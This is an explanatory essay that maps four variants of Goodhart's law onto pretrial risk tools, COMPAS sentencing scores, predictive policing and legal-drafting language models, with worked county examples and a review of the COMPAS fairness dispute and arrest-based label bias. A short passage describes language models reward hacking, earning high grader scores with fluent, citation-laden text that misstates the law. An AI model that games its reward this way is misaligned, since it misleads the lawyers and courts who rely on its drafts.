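# Goodhart's Law in Judicial Algorithms: Which Variant Explains Which Failure

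## What are the four Goodhart variants, and what do judicial algorithms optimise?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who arguably preceded Goodhart, made the closely related claim that the more a society relies on a social statistic to make decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. Both remarks were informal, and later writers have applied them to so many cases that it is no longer obvious what someone means by citing the law.

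The vagueness matters in criminal justice. US courts consult formulas that estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Police forces forecast where crime will occur and who will take part in it. Lawyers, and some judges, draft text with language models. In each case the people in charge want something they cannot observe when they decide, so they act on a number or a surface feature instead. Goodhart's law applies to all of these systems, but saying so is not very useful, because a bail formula that fails due to noisy data needs a different repair from one that fails because somebody gives it false answers.

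In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. The goal is what the optimiser intends, and the proxy is a measurable stand-in for it. Their main actor is a "regulator" that cares about a goal G but knows too little to act on it directly, so it acts on a proxy M. In the simplest version, the regulator admits only cases where M is at least some threshold c. A university that accepts everyone above a certain test score is a regulator, and so is a court that releases everyone below a certain risk score, though the inequality is reversed. A stricter threshold puts more optimisation pressure on the proxy.

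### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Garrabrant first proposed the four variants in an online post, and the paper with Manheim gives each a small formal model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that paper in *New paper* (2018), which illustrates all four variants with height and basketball. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, and their height directly helps them, so a coach who cannot watch every candidate play might reasonably choose by height.

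*Regressional Goodhart* arises because the proxy is imperfect. The model is M = G + X, where X is random noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but probably also has a high X, because both push M up. If G and X are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected goal value of a case with proxy value m is

m × var(G) / (var(G) + var(X)).

Where the two variances are equal, a candidate who scores two points above average will, on average, turn out to be only one point above average. A coach who drafts on height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height suggests. In MIRI's example, the best basketball player of the day was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not play as well. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

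It is also the mildest variant. Choosing on M still beats choosing at random, and an analyst can correct the forecast. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes doing this with a Bayesian estimate, which pulls extreme scores back towards the typical value and so removes the predictable disappointment. However, the correction may not help the coach choose better players, because it adds no new information about any of them. In the simple model above, it shrinks every score by the same factor, so the ranking does not change.

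*Extremal Goodhart* concerns proxy values far from those on which anyone checked the link to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two routes to it. Under "model insufficiency", the regulator has learned a simplified relationship that is roughly right in the observed range, so that M equals G plus an error term that stays small there and grows outside. An analyst who fits a straight line to a gently curved relationship makes almost no mistake in the middle and a large one at the ends, and selection for high M heads for the ends. More data or a richer model could in principle cure this. Under a "change of regime", the relationship itself differs between regions:

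G = M + x where M ≤ a, and G = M + y where M > a.

Here even a perfect fit below the boundary a gives the wrong answer above it. Their example is wind speed, which varies with altitude differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. The basketball case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, whose height came from a pituitary disorder and who needed leg braces to walk. Demski and Garrabrant find this variant especially worrying because the proxy may show no problem under weak selection and fail only when selection is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases.

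In both of these variants, the regulator only picks among cases that already exist. *Causal Goodhart* begins when the regulator changes something in the world. For example, a planner may use a good model of local wind to place windmills, but building enough of them changes the wind. The intervention itself breaks the relationship, even if the planner understood everything correctly beforehand. This can happen at three points in the causal chain.

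- The regulator may act on a shared cause of the goal and the proxy. If a teacher trains all pupils in test-taking skills, differences in those skills no longer link their results on two different tests, and the correlation between the tests falls. The pupils may all do better, but further selection on either test now tells the teacher less.
- The regulator may act on an intermediary that carries information from the goal to the proxy. Suppose that crime leads to emergency calls and calls lead to recorded crime. A police force that capped the number of calls it logged would have records that no longer moved with crime at all.
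- The regulator may set the proxy directly, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation.

In the basketball version, the roles have to swap, so height is the goal and skill is the proxy. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players are tall and takes up basketball. Practice improves their skill but doesn't make them taller.

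*Adversarial Goodhart* needs a second agent with its own aims. In one family of cases, which follows Campbell's remark, the regulator announces a proxy M_R = G_R + X, where X is whatever moves the proxy without serving the goal. The agent sees this choice and picks a metric M_A = G_A · X, which ties its own goal G_A to the same X. If X is centred on zero and independent of G_A, then M_A and G_A are uncorrelated across all cases. But the regulator keeps only cases with high M_R, in which X tends to be positive, so M_A and G_A become positively correlated within that group. The regulator's selection therefore serves the agent's goal. Aspiring professionals who lie about their height are a cruder example, since the lie improves the proxy without serving the goal.

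The other family is the cobra effect, named after a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant call "supposed". In the story, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. An incentive adds the regulator's proxy, M_R, to the agent's existing goal. The agent then looks for an action that the regulator overlooked because nobody had ever taken it, such as breeding cobras, and takes it. In a non-causal version, the agent leaves the causal structure unchanged but selects so hard on the proxy that regressional or extremal errors get worse.

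The adversarial variant therefore works through the other three, and a single failure can fall under two variants. Telling them apart requires evidence about who acted, on what, and when. Demski and Garrabrant add that the variants appear in a rough order as optimisation becomes more powerful, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They do not prove this ordering, and the formal models do not guarantee it.

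*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's original post, argues that the regressional variant is not Goodhart's law, and that the taxonomy leaves in the background several failures that arise between a principal and an agent. The first objection has some force. In the model M = G + X, the relationship never collapses in the ordinary sense, since cases with a higher M always have a higher expected G. But the correlation weakens inside the selected group, just as height no longer separates good players from bad ones when everyone is tall. It still seems sensible to keep the category for courts, because ordinary prediction error is the first explanation to rule out.

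### Goals and proxies in four kinds of legal system

No published study appears to have applied these four variants to the range of systems that courts, police and lawyers use. The assignments in the table below are inferences from how each kind of system works, and a different definition of the goal would change some of them.

| System | Goal | Proxy | Who acts on it | What they select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
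| Pretrial tools, such as the PSA | Released defendants return to court and commit no crimes | Scores for missed hearings and new arrests | A judge, with a local policy that links scores to conditions | Defendants to release, supervise or detain |
| Sentencing tools, such as COMPAS | Fewer crimes after the sentence | A score for the risk of reoffending | Judges, probation officers, corrections agencies | Offenders for custody, supervision or treatment |
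| Place-based policing forecasts | Less crime in an area | Forecast of recorded crime in each small cell of a map | Police commanders | Places to patrol |
| Person-based policing forecasts | Less violence | A ranking of named people, drawn largely from police records | Police officers and their partner agencies | People to watch, visit or warn |
| Language models that draft legal text | A correct and well-founded legal answer | In training, likely text and high ratings; in use, fluent prose and plausible citations | The developer, then the lawyer or judge | Model behaviour, then drafts |

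In the criminal justice rows, the proxy is two steps from the goal. A risk score estimates the chance of a recorded event, usually an arrest, which stands in for a crime. If police record crime unevenly, a tool can predict arrests very well and still mislead about crime.

### Pretrial release: the PSA

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best-known American pretrial tools. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* reports that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, as have many counties and cities elsewhere. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the tool's builders started with nine datasets covering 1,515,051 cases. They kept the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before trial, because only released defendants can miss a hearing or commit a new offence in the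 community. They narrowed 960 candidate risk factors to nine.

Those nine factors feed three separate forecasts. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* defines them precisely. "Failure to appear" means that a person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or something similar. "New criminal arrest" means any arrest during pretrial release, including an arrest by citation or summons, and "new violent criminal arrest" is the same for a violent offence. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives the points for each answer:

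| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either kind | 1 | – | 1 |
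| Prior violent convictions: one or two / three or more | – | 1 / 2 | 1 / 2 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years: one / two or more | 2 / 4 | 1 / 2 | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals are then converted to a scale from 1 to 6, and the third to a yes-or-no "violence flag" that appears at four points. For example, a 21-year-old with a pending charge and one old misdemeanour conviction who is arrested for a non-violent offence gets 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 points for new arrest, which converts to a 4, and 2 points for failure to appear, which converts to a 3, with no flag. At 23, the same person would lose the two age points and drop to a 3 for new arrest. The scale is coarse at the top, where any new-arrest total from nine to thirteen points becomes a 6.

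The rules for using the tool matter as much as its formula. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids users to merge the three scores into one or to calculate them by hand. Each jurisdiction must also write its own Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions such as supervision. Two counties can therefore use the same formula but put quite different pressure on it. Judges in both counties may still set the recommendation aside.

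### Sentencing: COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a product of the private company Northpointe, now trading as Equivant. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) dates the first version to 1998 and describes a tool for placement, supervision and case management that agencies can configure for different stages of a case. Some courts also use it at sentencing. A *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) on the State Bar of Michigan's website says the purpose of what it calls evidence-based sentencing is to assess an offender's risk and needs and recommend programmes that will reduce reoffending.

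The construction is more elaborate than that of the PSA and much harder to inspect. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe the steps from the company's documentation. An assessor gathers 137 variables through a questionnaire. Some come from criminal records, while others depend on the person's own account, such as how hard it is to find a job that pays more than the minimum wage. The software condenses the answers into subscales and then adds these up with weights that the company does not publish. For violent reoffending the documented formula is, in outline:

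raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance.

The general score draws on other measures, mainly criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency, according to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016).

Rudin and colleagues tested whether the documented COMPAS formula matches real scores from Broward County, Florida. If the score changed linearly with age, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history, would fall on a straight line, but they do not. In the researchers' reconstruction, ten more years of age lower the general raw score by about 0.56 for a person in their twenties and by about 0.21 for a person in their fifties. They acknowledge that this reconstruction is a conjecture, because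 they lacked many of the questionnaire answers and only the company could confirm it. Even so, the finding means that a court relying on COMPAS may not know exactly which traits it is selecting for.

A judge or probation officer sees a decile from 1 to 10 rather than a raw score. The decile ranks the person against a "norm group" of other offenders and does not by itself give a probability of reoffending. According to the guide, a score of 4 means that about 60 per cent of the norm group look riskier and 30 per cent less risky. Typically 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high. The agency chooses the norm group, so the same answers can produce a different decile elsewhere.

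### Where the optimising happens

Most risk tools do not keep learning and pushing towards a target, though the label "AI" suggests that they do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that most deployed instruments rest on older actuarial statistics rather than machine learning. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The only clear exception the review identified is a Pennsylvania parole tool that uses a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

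Developers optimised these tools when they searched for factors and weights that predicted the recorded outcome. A finished points table cannot search for high scores or exploit a flaw in its own data. The optimiser in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense is usually the institution that uses the score. It may be a court that releases people with low scores and detains people with high ones, or an agency that reserves its treatment places for the top deciles. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool computes a prediction from recorded characteristics X, such as age and prior convictions. The judge forms a separate prediction from X and information missing from the record, with some noise from factors such as fatigue, and then makes the decision D, which may also take deterrence or retribution into account. The pressure on the proxy is only as strong as the score's influence on D, so a sound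 criticism of the formula may have little practical weight in a courtroom where judges ignore the score.

Policing forecasts rank either places or people. A place-based program uses the dates, locations and types of past recorded crimes to rank small areas for the coming shift. A person-based program ranks individuals, typically using arrests and other police contacts. Either may use a simple formula or a learned model, but again the police force turns the ranking into patrols and visits. Unlike with bail scores, officers on patrol produce many of the records used in the next forecast, so the force, as regulator, affects how crime is measured as well as the city itself. Pretrial detention has a related problem, because a court that detains a person never observes what that person would have done if released.

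Language models differ from all of these because optimisation shapes the system itself. A developer first adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts the next word in a large body of human writing. Further training then rewards responses that human or automated graders rate highly. Both targets are proxies, because text can resemble a good brief and still misstate the law, and a hurried grader may reward confident prose with a full set of citations. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The pressure comes from an enormous number of small adjustments made before any lawyer uses the program, and the regulator who chose the proxy is a software company rather than a court.

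A lawyer who asks for three drafts and files the most persuasive one adds a second round of selection, which also relies on a proxy unless the lawyer reads the cited cases first.

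## How can we tell which variant caused a failure?

Suppose that a county's risk score stops matching what defendants do after release. Any of the four variants could produce that mismatch, and the final numbers alone will often leave several of them possible. Manheim and Garrabrant define the variants by mechanism and give no procedure for diagnosing them. But each mechanism needs a different condition, so an analyst can look for the condition under which the gap between proxy and goal appears. Four tests follow from the definitions:

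- Regressional Goodhart is the likely cause if the gap appears as soon as somebody ranks people by score, before anyone acts on the ranking, and grows steadily with distance from the average.
- Extremal Goodhart is likely if the gap appears only at extreme scores, or only among kinds of people who were missing from the developer's data.
- Causal Goodhart is likely if the gap appears only where the authority acted on the score, while similar people whom it left alone still match the forecast. The most reliable way to find out is to choose at random whom to act on.
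- Adversarial Goodhart is likely if the gap appears only once people with other aims know what the score measures.

### One county, four patterns

An invented county has 1,000 defendants a year. Of these, 200 have a true 20 per cent chance of committing an offence, 600 have a 30 per cent chance and 200 have a 40 per cent chance, so about 300 will offend. In this example the county learns of every offence, though no real county does.

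The county's score measures true risk with some noise. At every level of true risk, the score is ten points too low for one defendant in five, ten points too high for another one in five, and correct for the rest. In the first year, the court releases everyone and only files the scores.

| Raw score | People | Offenders forecast | Actual offenders | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 8 | 20% |
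| 20% | 240 | 48 | 60 | 25% |
| 30% | 440 | 132 | 132 | 30% |
| 40% | 240 | 96 | 84 | 35% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 16 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 30% |

The overall forecast is exactly right. But among the 280 people with scores of 40 or 50 per cent, the scores imply that 116 will offend, and only 100 do. In the 40 per cent band, for example, half the people really have that risk, while the other half have a 30 per cent risk and were scored too high. The lowest scores underestimate risk. This is the regressional pattern, and it appears even though the court has done nothing to anyone. As in the simple model of noise, people with higher scores still offend more often.

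Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use that last feature as a check in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study of how language models respond to training against an imperfect score. If offending falls as scores rise, either the noise has an unusual distribution or another variant is involved.

The county now replaces each raw score with the rate observed at that score. Each of the next three cases starts from these corrected forecasts and changes one thing about the county.

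| Corrected forecast | Offenders if the forecast holds | Extremal: top band differs | Causal: court supervises half of the top two bands | Adversarial: lawyers coach defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 50 of 160 |
| 25% | 60 of 240 | 60 of 240 | 60 of 240 | 60 of 240 |
| 30% | 132 of 440 | 132 of 440 | 132 of 440 | 132 of 440 |
| 35% | 84 of 240 | 84 of 240 | 21 of 120 supervised, 42 of 120 not | 42 of 120 |
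| 40% | 16 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 4 of 20 supervised, 8 of 20 not | 16 of 40 |

For the extremal case, suppose that the developer had no data on anyone in the top band and extended the trend from the bands below. In this county, the top band consists of older people with very long records, most of whom have stopped offending. Only 4 of the 40 offend, while every other band matches its forecast. The damage depends on how narrowly the court selects. If it concentrates on the 280 highest scores, it finds 88 offenders instead of the forecast 100, a shortfall it might not notice, but if it concentrates on the top 40, it finds 4 instead of 16. Offending also drops from 35 to 10 per cent between the last two bands, a reversal that ordinary noise would not produce.

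In the causal case, people in the top band behave normally again, but the court now places high scorers under close supervision. It has room for only half of the 280, so it chooses them by lottery after everyone has a score. Supervision halves offending, with 25 of the 140 supervised people offending compared with 50 of the 140 others. The forecast was right for the unsupervised group. If the court had supervised all 280, it would have seen 50 offenders instead of the forecast 100, and could not have told whether supervision worked or the forecasts had been too high all along.

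A successful programme counts as a Goodhart effect because the authority's own action broke the link between the score and the outcome, which can do harm later if somebody trains a new tool on these records. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A model that predicted hospital readmission rated asthma patients as lower risk because hospitals tended to send them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care would have wrongly given asthma patients low priority. An intervention that made people more likely to offend would show up in the same comparison with the sign reversed.

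In the adversarial case, there is no supervision and the score depends partly on an interview. A group of lawyers works out which answers lower the score. Half of the people in the 35 per cent band then falsely claim to have a steady job and a settled home, and fall to the lowest band. Their behaviour does not change, so 42 of these 120 people offend and the county total is still 300. But the lowest band now has an offending rate of 31 per cent, slightly above that of the middle band. An analyst could compare results from before and after the lawyers learned the formula, or between courts where lawyers knew it and courts where they did not. The analyst could also check whether the interview answers shifted while the official records stayed the same.

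In a real county, chance would make all of these patterns harder to see. The regressional gap among the 280 high scorers is about two standard deviations, so one year of data might not establish it. The other gaps are each more than three standard deviations, but they would shrink quickly if the top band were less unusual or fewer people lied.

### Failures that are not Goodhart effects

Many failures of legal algorithms do not involve optimisation breaking the link between proxy and goal. In some cases, the goal was wrong from the start. Wang and colleagues mention that police may want to issue as many speeding tickets as possible while society wants safer roads. If the police do want tickets, their measure works perfectly, and the objection is to their goal. The diagnosis changes if they want safer roads and count tickets as a proxy. An analyst must therefore decide whose goal is at issue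 before applying any of the tests.

A criminal record can be biased without any Goodhart effect. Suppose that police detect half of all offences in one district and a quarter in the next, and did so before anyone built a tool. The record's bias stays the same however hard the court selects on it. The bias becomes part of a Goodhart effect only if selection or intervention widens the gap in detection rates, for example by sending more patrols to the district with more recorded crime.

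Wang and colleagues use the term "Goodhart's law" more narrowly. They list seven recurring shortcomings of tools that predict what individuals will do, and apply the term only to strategic behaviour by the people being scored. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, at least two of the other shortcomings can also involve Goodhart effects. The effect is causal when decisions change the predicted outcome, and it can be extremal when the data do not match the place of use, if selection is what leads to the unfamiliar cases. A court that buys a tool developed on a different population has a data problem even if it never selects on the score.

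Plain mistakes in handling data do not count either. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found a processing error in the data behind ProPublica's 2016 investigation, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The error had raised the two-year reoffending rate in the dataset to 45.1 per cent, and a simple correction lowered it to 36.2 per cent. Pressure on a proxy had not caused the error, and the remedy was to fix the data. The error affected how often a high score proved correct, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, which were the subject of the dispute.

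### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later criminal records. For its main comparison, it kept 7,214 pretrial defendants with two years of follow-up and treated every score above "low" as a prediction of reoffending. It measured reoffending by new arrests.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
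|---|---|---|
| Low score, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher scorers who were rearrested | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who got a higher score. It was 805 out of 1,795 for black defendants and 349 out of 1,488 for white defendants. On this measure, COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as risky almost twice as often as white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

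Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the data in a 2016 rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and disagreed with ProPublica. They held that the accepted test of bias is whether a given score predicts the same thing for each race. Among low scorers, 29 per cent of white and 35 per cent of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 53 and 56 per cent of medium scorers and 73 and 75 per cent of high scorers. They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium scores with high ones, and had used pretrial defendants to test scales meant for people under supervision after their cases had ended. Northpointe, the tool's maker, similarly defended it by arguing that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both races.

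The objection about lumping does not overturn ProPublica's finding. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) raised the cut-off to 7 and still found a large imbalance in error rates. She also confirmed that COMPAS is roughly calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate whatever their group. Both sides had therefore reported something true about the same scores.

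Chouldechova explains how this can happen with a formula that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the group's base rate, the share who reoffend, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. In her data the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

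In a hypothetical example, two groups have 1,000 people each. In both groups, a tool flags 70 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the group with the higher base rate, 510 people reoffend and the tool flags 357 of them. Since those 357 are 60 per cent of everyone flagged, the tool also flags 238 of the 490 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 49 per cent. In the other group, 390 people reoffend and the tool flags 273 of them. It also flags 182 of the 610 who do not, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. The difference between the two false positive rates comes entirely from the base rates.

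Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They consider three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not reoffend. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y that of people who do. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the average score equals the base rate:

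(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y).

If x and y are the same in both groups, then p must be too. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, where the fraction is undefined and every prediction is correct. *Inherent Trade-Offs* also covers approximate versions of the conditions, so a small tolerance for error does not remove the conflict. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) likewise concludes that no method can satisfy all kinds of fairness at once except in trivial cases, and names unequal base rates as a major complication in practice.

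None of the four variants explains this conflict. It would exist even if the court released everyone and never used the scores, so it does not depend on selection. It also occurs with ordinary scores and familiar people. Choosing whom to detain by lottery would not remove it, nor would perfectly honest answers. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that the result applies equally when people make the assessments, so the conflict can arise without an algorithm.

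The arithmetic is only a limited defence of COMPAS. Some imbalance must remain while high scores mean the same thing for both groups, but a court could drop that condition by setting different cut-offs for each group and accepting that a "high" label would then mean different things. The arithmetic also doesn't establish that the base rates are sound, since they count arrests. Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and choosing between the kinds of error seems to be a matter for legislatures and courts. Better prediction cannot settle that choice for them unless it is perfect.

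### Overlap between the variants

One objection to the four labels is that real failures will rarely be as clean as the one in the invented county. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the variants often occur together. Defendants have little reason to lie until a court acts on their answers, so a county that starts using a score may set off causal and adversarial effects in the same month. Comparing the years before and after would mix the two. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that the same mistake about causes can lead to different variants. A regulator that overlooks a shared cause of the proxy and the goal makes a worse regressional or extremal error if it only selects on the proxy, and a causal error if it intervenes.

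Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Suppose informative answers tend to be both long and good. A scoring model may then learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score yields longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like ordinary noise in their experiments.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Gao and colleagues apply "causal" to a misleading correlation under selection, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant reserve it for cases where the regulator's action changes the relationship, and would classify the length example as regressional or extremal. Manheim and Garrabrant's usage suits courts better, because courts act on people as well as rank them. But the objection is right that many failures will not have a single correct label, and an analyst should not expect the tests to supply one.

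The tests can still separate causes that operate together because they use different comparisons. In the invented county, the lottery comes after the interview, so nobody knows during the interview who will be supervised. Lying therefore cannot explain a difference between the two halves of the lottery. If the lawyers learned the formula at different times in different courts, the county could also estimate the effect of coaching from the same year's data.

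The distinction matters when the remedies conflict. The usual response to a failing forecast is to retrain the tool on recent outcomes. This works in the extremal case, where it correctly lowers the top band's forecast from 40 to 10 per cent. In the causal case it is dangerous. If the county had supervised all 280 high scorers, a retrained tool would rate them at about 18 per cent. The court might then stop supervising them, and their offending rate would return to 36 per cent. The court needs a separate forecast for each decision it could take. In the adversarial case, retraining raises the forecast for the lowest band to 31 per cent, which is unfair to the 40 people who answered truthfully and whose real rate is 20 per cent. Checking the claims about jobs and housing would be fairer. Keeping the formula secret might also reduce the lying, but it would make the score harder for defendants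 to challenge and would not help with noise or unfamiliar cases.

A court doesn't always need to know which variant caused a failure. If it only wants accurate forecasts for people like those it has already released, and does not plan to treat them differently, it can correct the scores against observed outcomes whether the excess came from random noise or an overlooked shared cause.

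## Why does a better predictor of rearrest not always predict crime better?

Shrinking extreme scores towards the average makes a court's forecasts right overall, but it doesn't show which defendants the score has ranked wrongly. The correction is also based mostly on arrests, while the court cares about crime.

### What shrinkage repairs

Suppose a court ranks 10,000 defendants by a risk score. The score and true risk are both normally distributed, measured in standard deviations from the average, and have a correlation of 0.5. A person's expected true risk is then half their score.

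The top 5 per cent are the people whose scores exceed 1.645. Their average score is the height of the normal curve at that point divided by the share of people above it, or 0.103/0.05 = 2.06. Their average true risk is only 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03. A stricter cut-off makes the shortfall larger:

| Group selected | Average score | Average true risk | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
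| Top 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Shrinkage multiplies every score by 0.5, which correctly lowers the forecast for the top 5 per cent to 1.03, but the same 500 people are still at the top. Under these assumptions, only about 120 of them are among the 500 riskiest defendants, and about 60 are less risky than average. The court cannot identify those 60 from their scores, because true risk among people with the same score still varies with a standard deviation of 0.87.

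Shrinking scores toward the mean can change their ranking if some are noisier than others. An analyst who knows that one defendant's score rests on full records and another's on a few lines should shrink the second score more, and it may fall below the first. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, and the court needs new information about the defendants to improve it. If another risk factor raised the correlation between score and true risk from 0.5 to 0.7, the true risk of the top-scoring 5 per cent would average 1.44 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.03.

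Developers therefore have a good reason to add any feature that improves prediction. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that this reasoning holds if the recorded outcome equals the true outcome plus an error that is independent of every feature. No feature can then help predict the error, so a feature that improves prediction of the recorded outcome must also improve prediction of the true outcome.

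If police arrested the same share of all offenders, arrest rates would understate crime but still rank people in the same order. When that share varies with something the model can learn, the result is label bias, a systematic error in the outcome that developers train a tool to predict.

### Arrest rates for violent crime

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) measured how the share varies for violent crime. They used the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of the incidents they know about, including those that lead to no arrest. Their sample was about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White.

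| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

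In these data, police were more likely to arrest White offenders than Black offenders, especially for robbery and assault. This may surprise readers who expect arrest records to overstate offending by Black people. Much of the gap comes from where the offences occurred. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 per cent in and around Nashville. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 per cent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and 5 per cent of those by White offenders, so the statewide gap in arrest rates was 20 percentage points.

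The researchers then ran a separate logistic regression for each offence, controlling for factors such as weapons, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender and the police agency. The odds of arrest were about 27 per cent higher for White robbery suspects than for Black ones. The difference was tiny for assaults and not statistically significant for rape or murder.

However, the estimate for race changed when analysts gave more weight to one kind of incident. In a correctly specified model, it should stay about the same. Being White was typically associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was White, but the association was weaker or even reversed when the victim was Black. Fogliato and colleagues therefore warn against treating any single number as the effect of race. They suggest that police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or that communities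 with reason to distrust the police may cooperate less, but they cannot determine from their data whether either explanation is correct.

When arrest rates differ, a tool that predicts rearrest can misjudge the risk of crime, whatever the reason for the difference. If two people will each commit exactly one simple assault, one in Nashville and the other in Memphis, a tool that predicted rearrest perfectly would rate the person in Nashville as about twice as risky, because an arrest is about twice as likely there. Arrest rates also differ between offences. Averaged across states, they were 29 per cent for rape and 63 per cent for aggravated assault, so a tool may underestimate how often sex offenders reoffend.

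These figures cover only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019. The database also counts most Hispanic people as White.

For drug crime, the error appears to run the other way. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) cites survey evidence that White people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for doing so. The PSA's new-arrest score counts arrests of every kind, so it probably combines errors in opposite directions.

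### How little error it takes

Fogliato and colleagues (2020) examine how much error of this kind would overturn a finding about fairness. They focus on "hidden recidivists", people who reoffend without being arrested. For simplicity, the researchers assume that there are no false arrests and that all hidden recidivists are white. They then calculate the best and worst cases across every way of distributing these people among the scores.

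Very little error in the data on reoffending would make COMPAS fail a calibration test that it now passes. It would be enough if just 20 white defendants with a score of 8 had reoffended undetected. Assuming that they all had the same score is extreme, but the number rises only to 30 if at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at each score went undetected.

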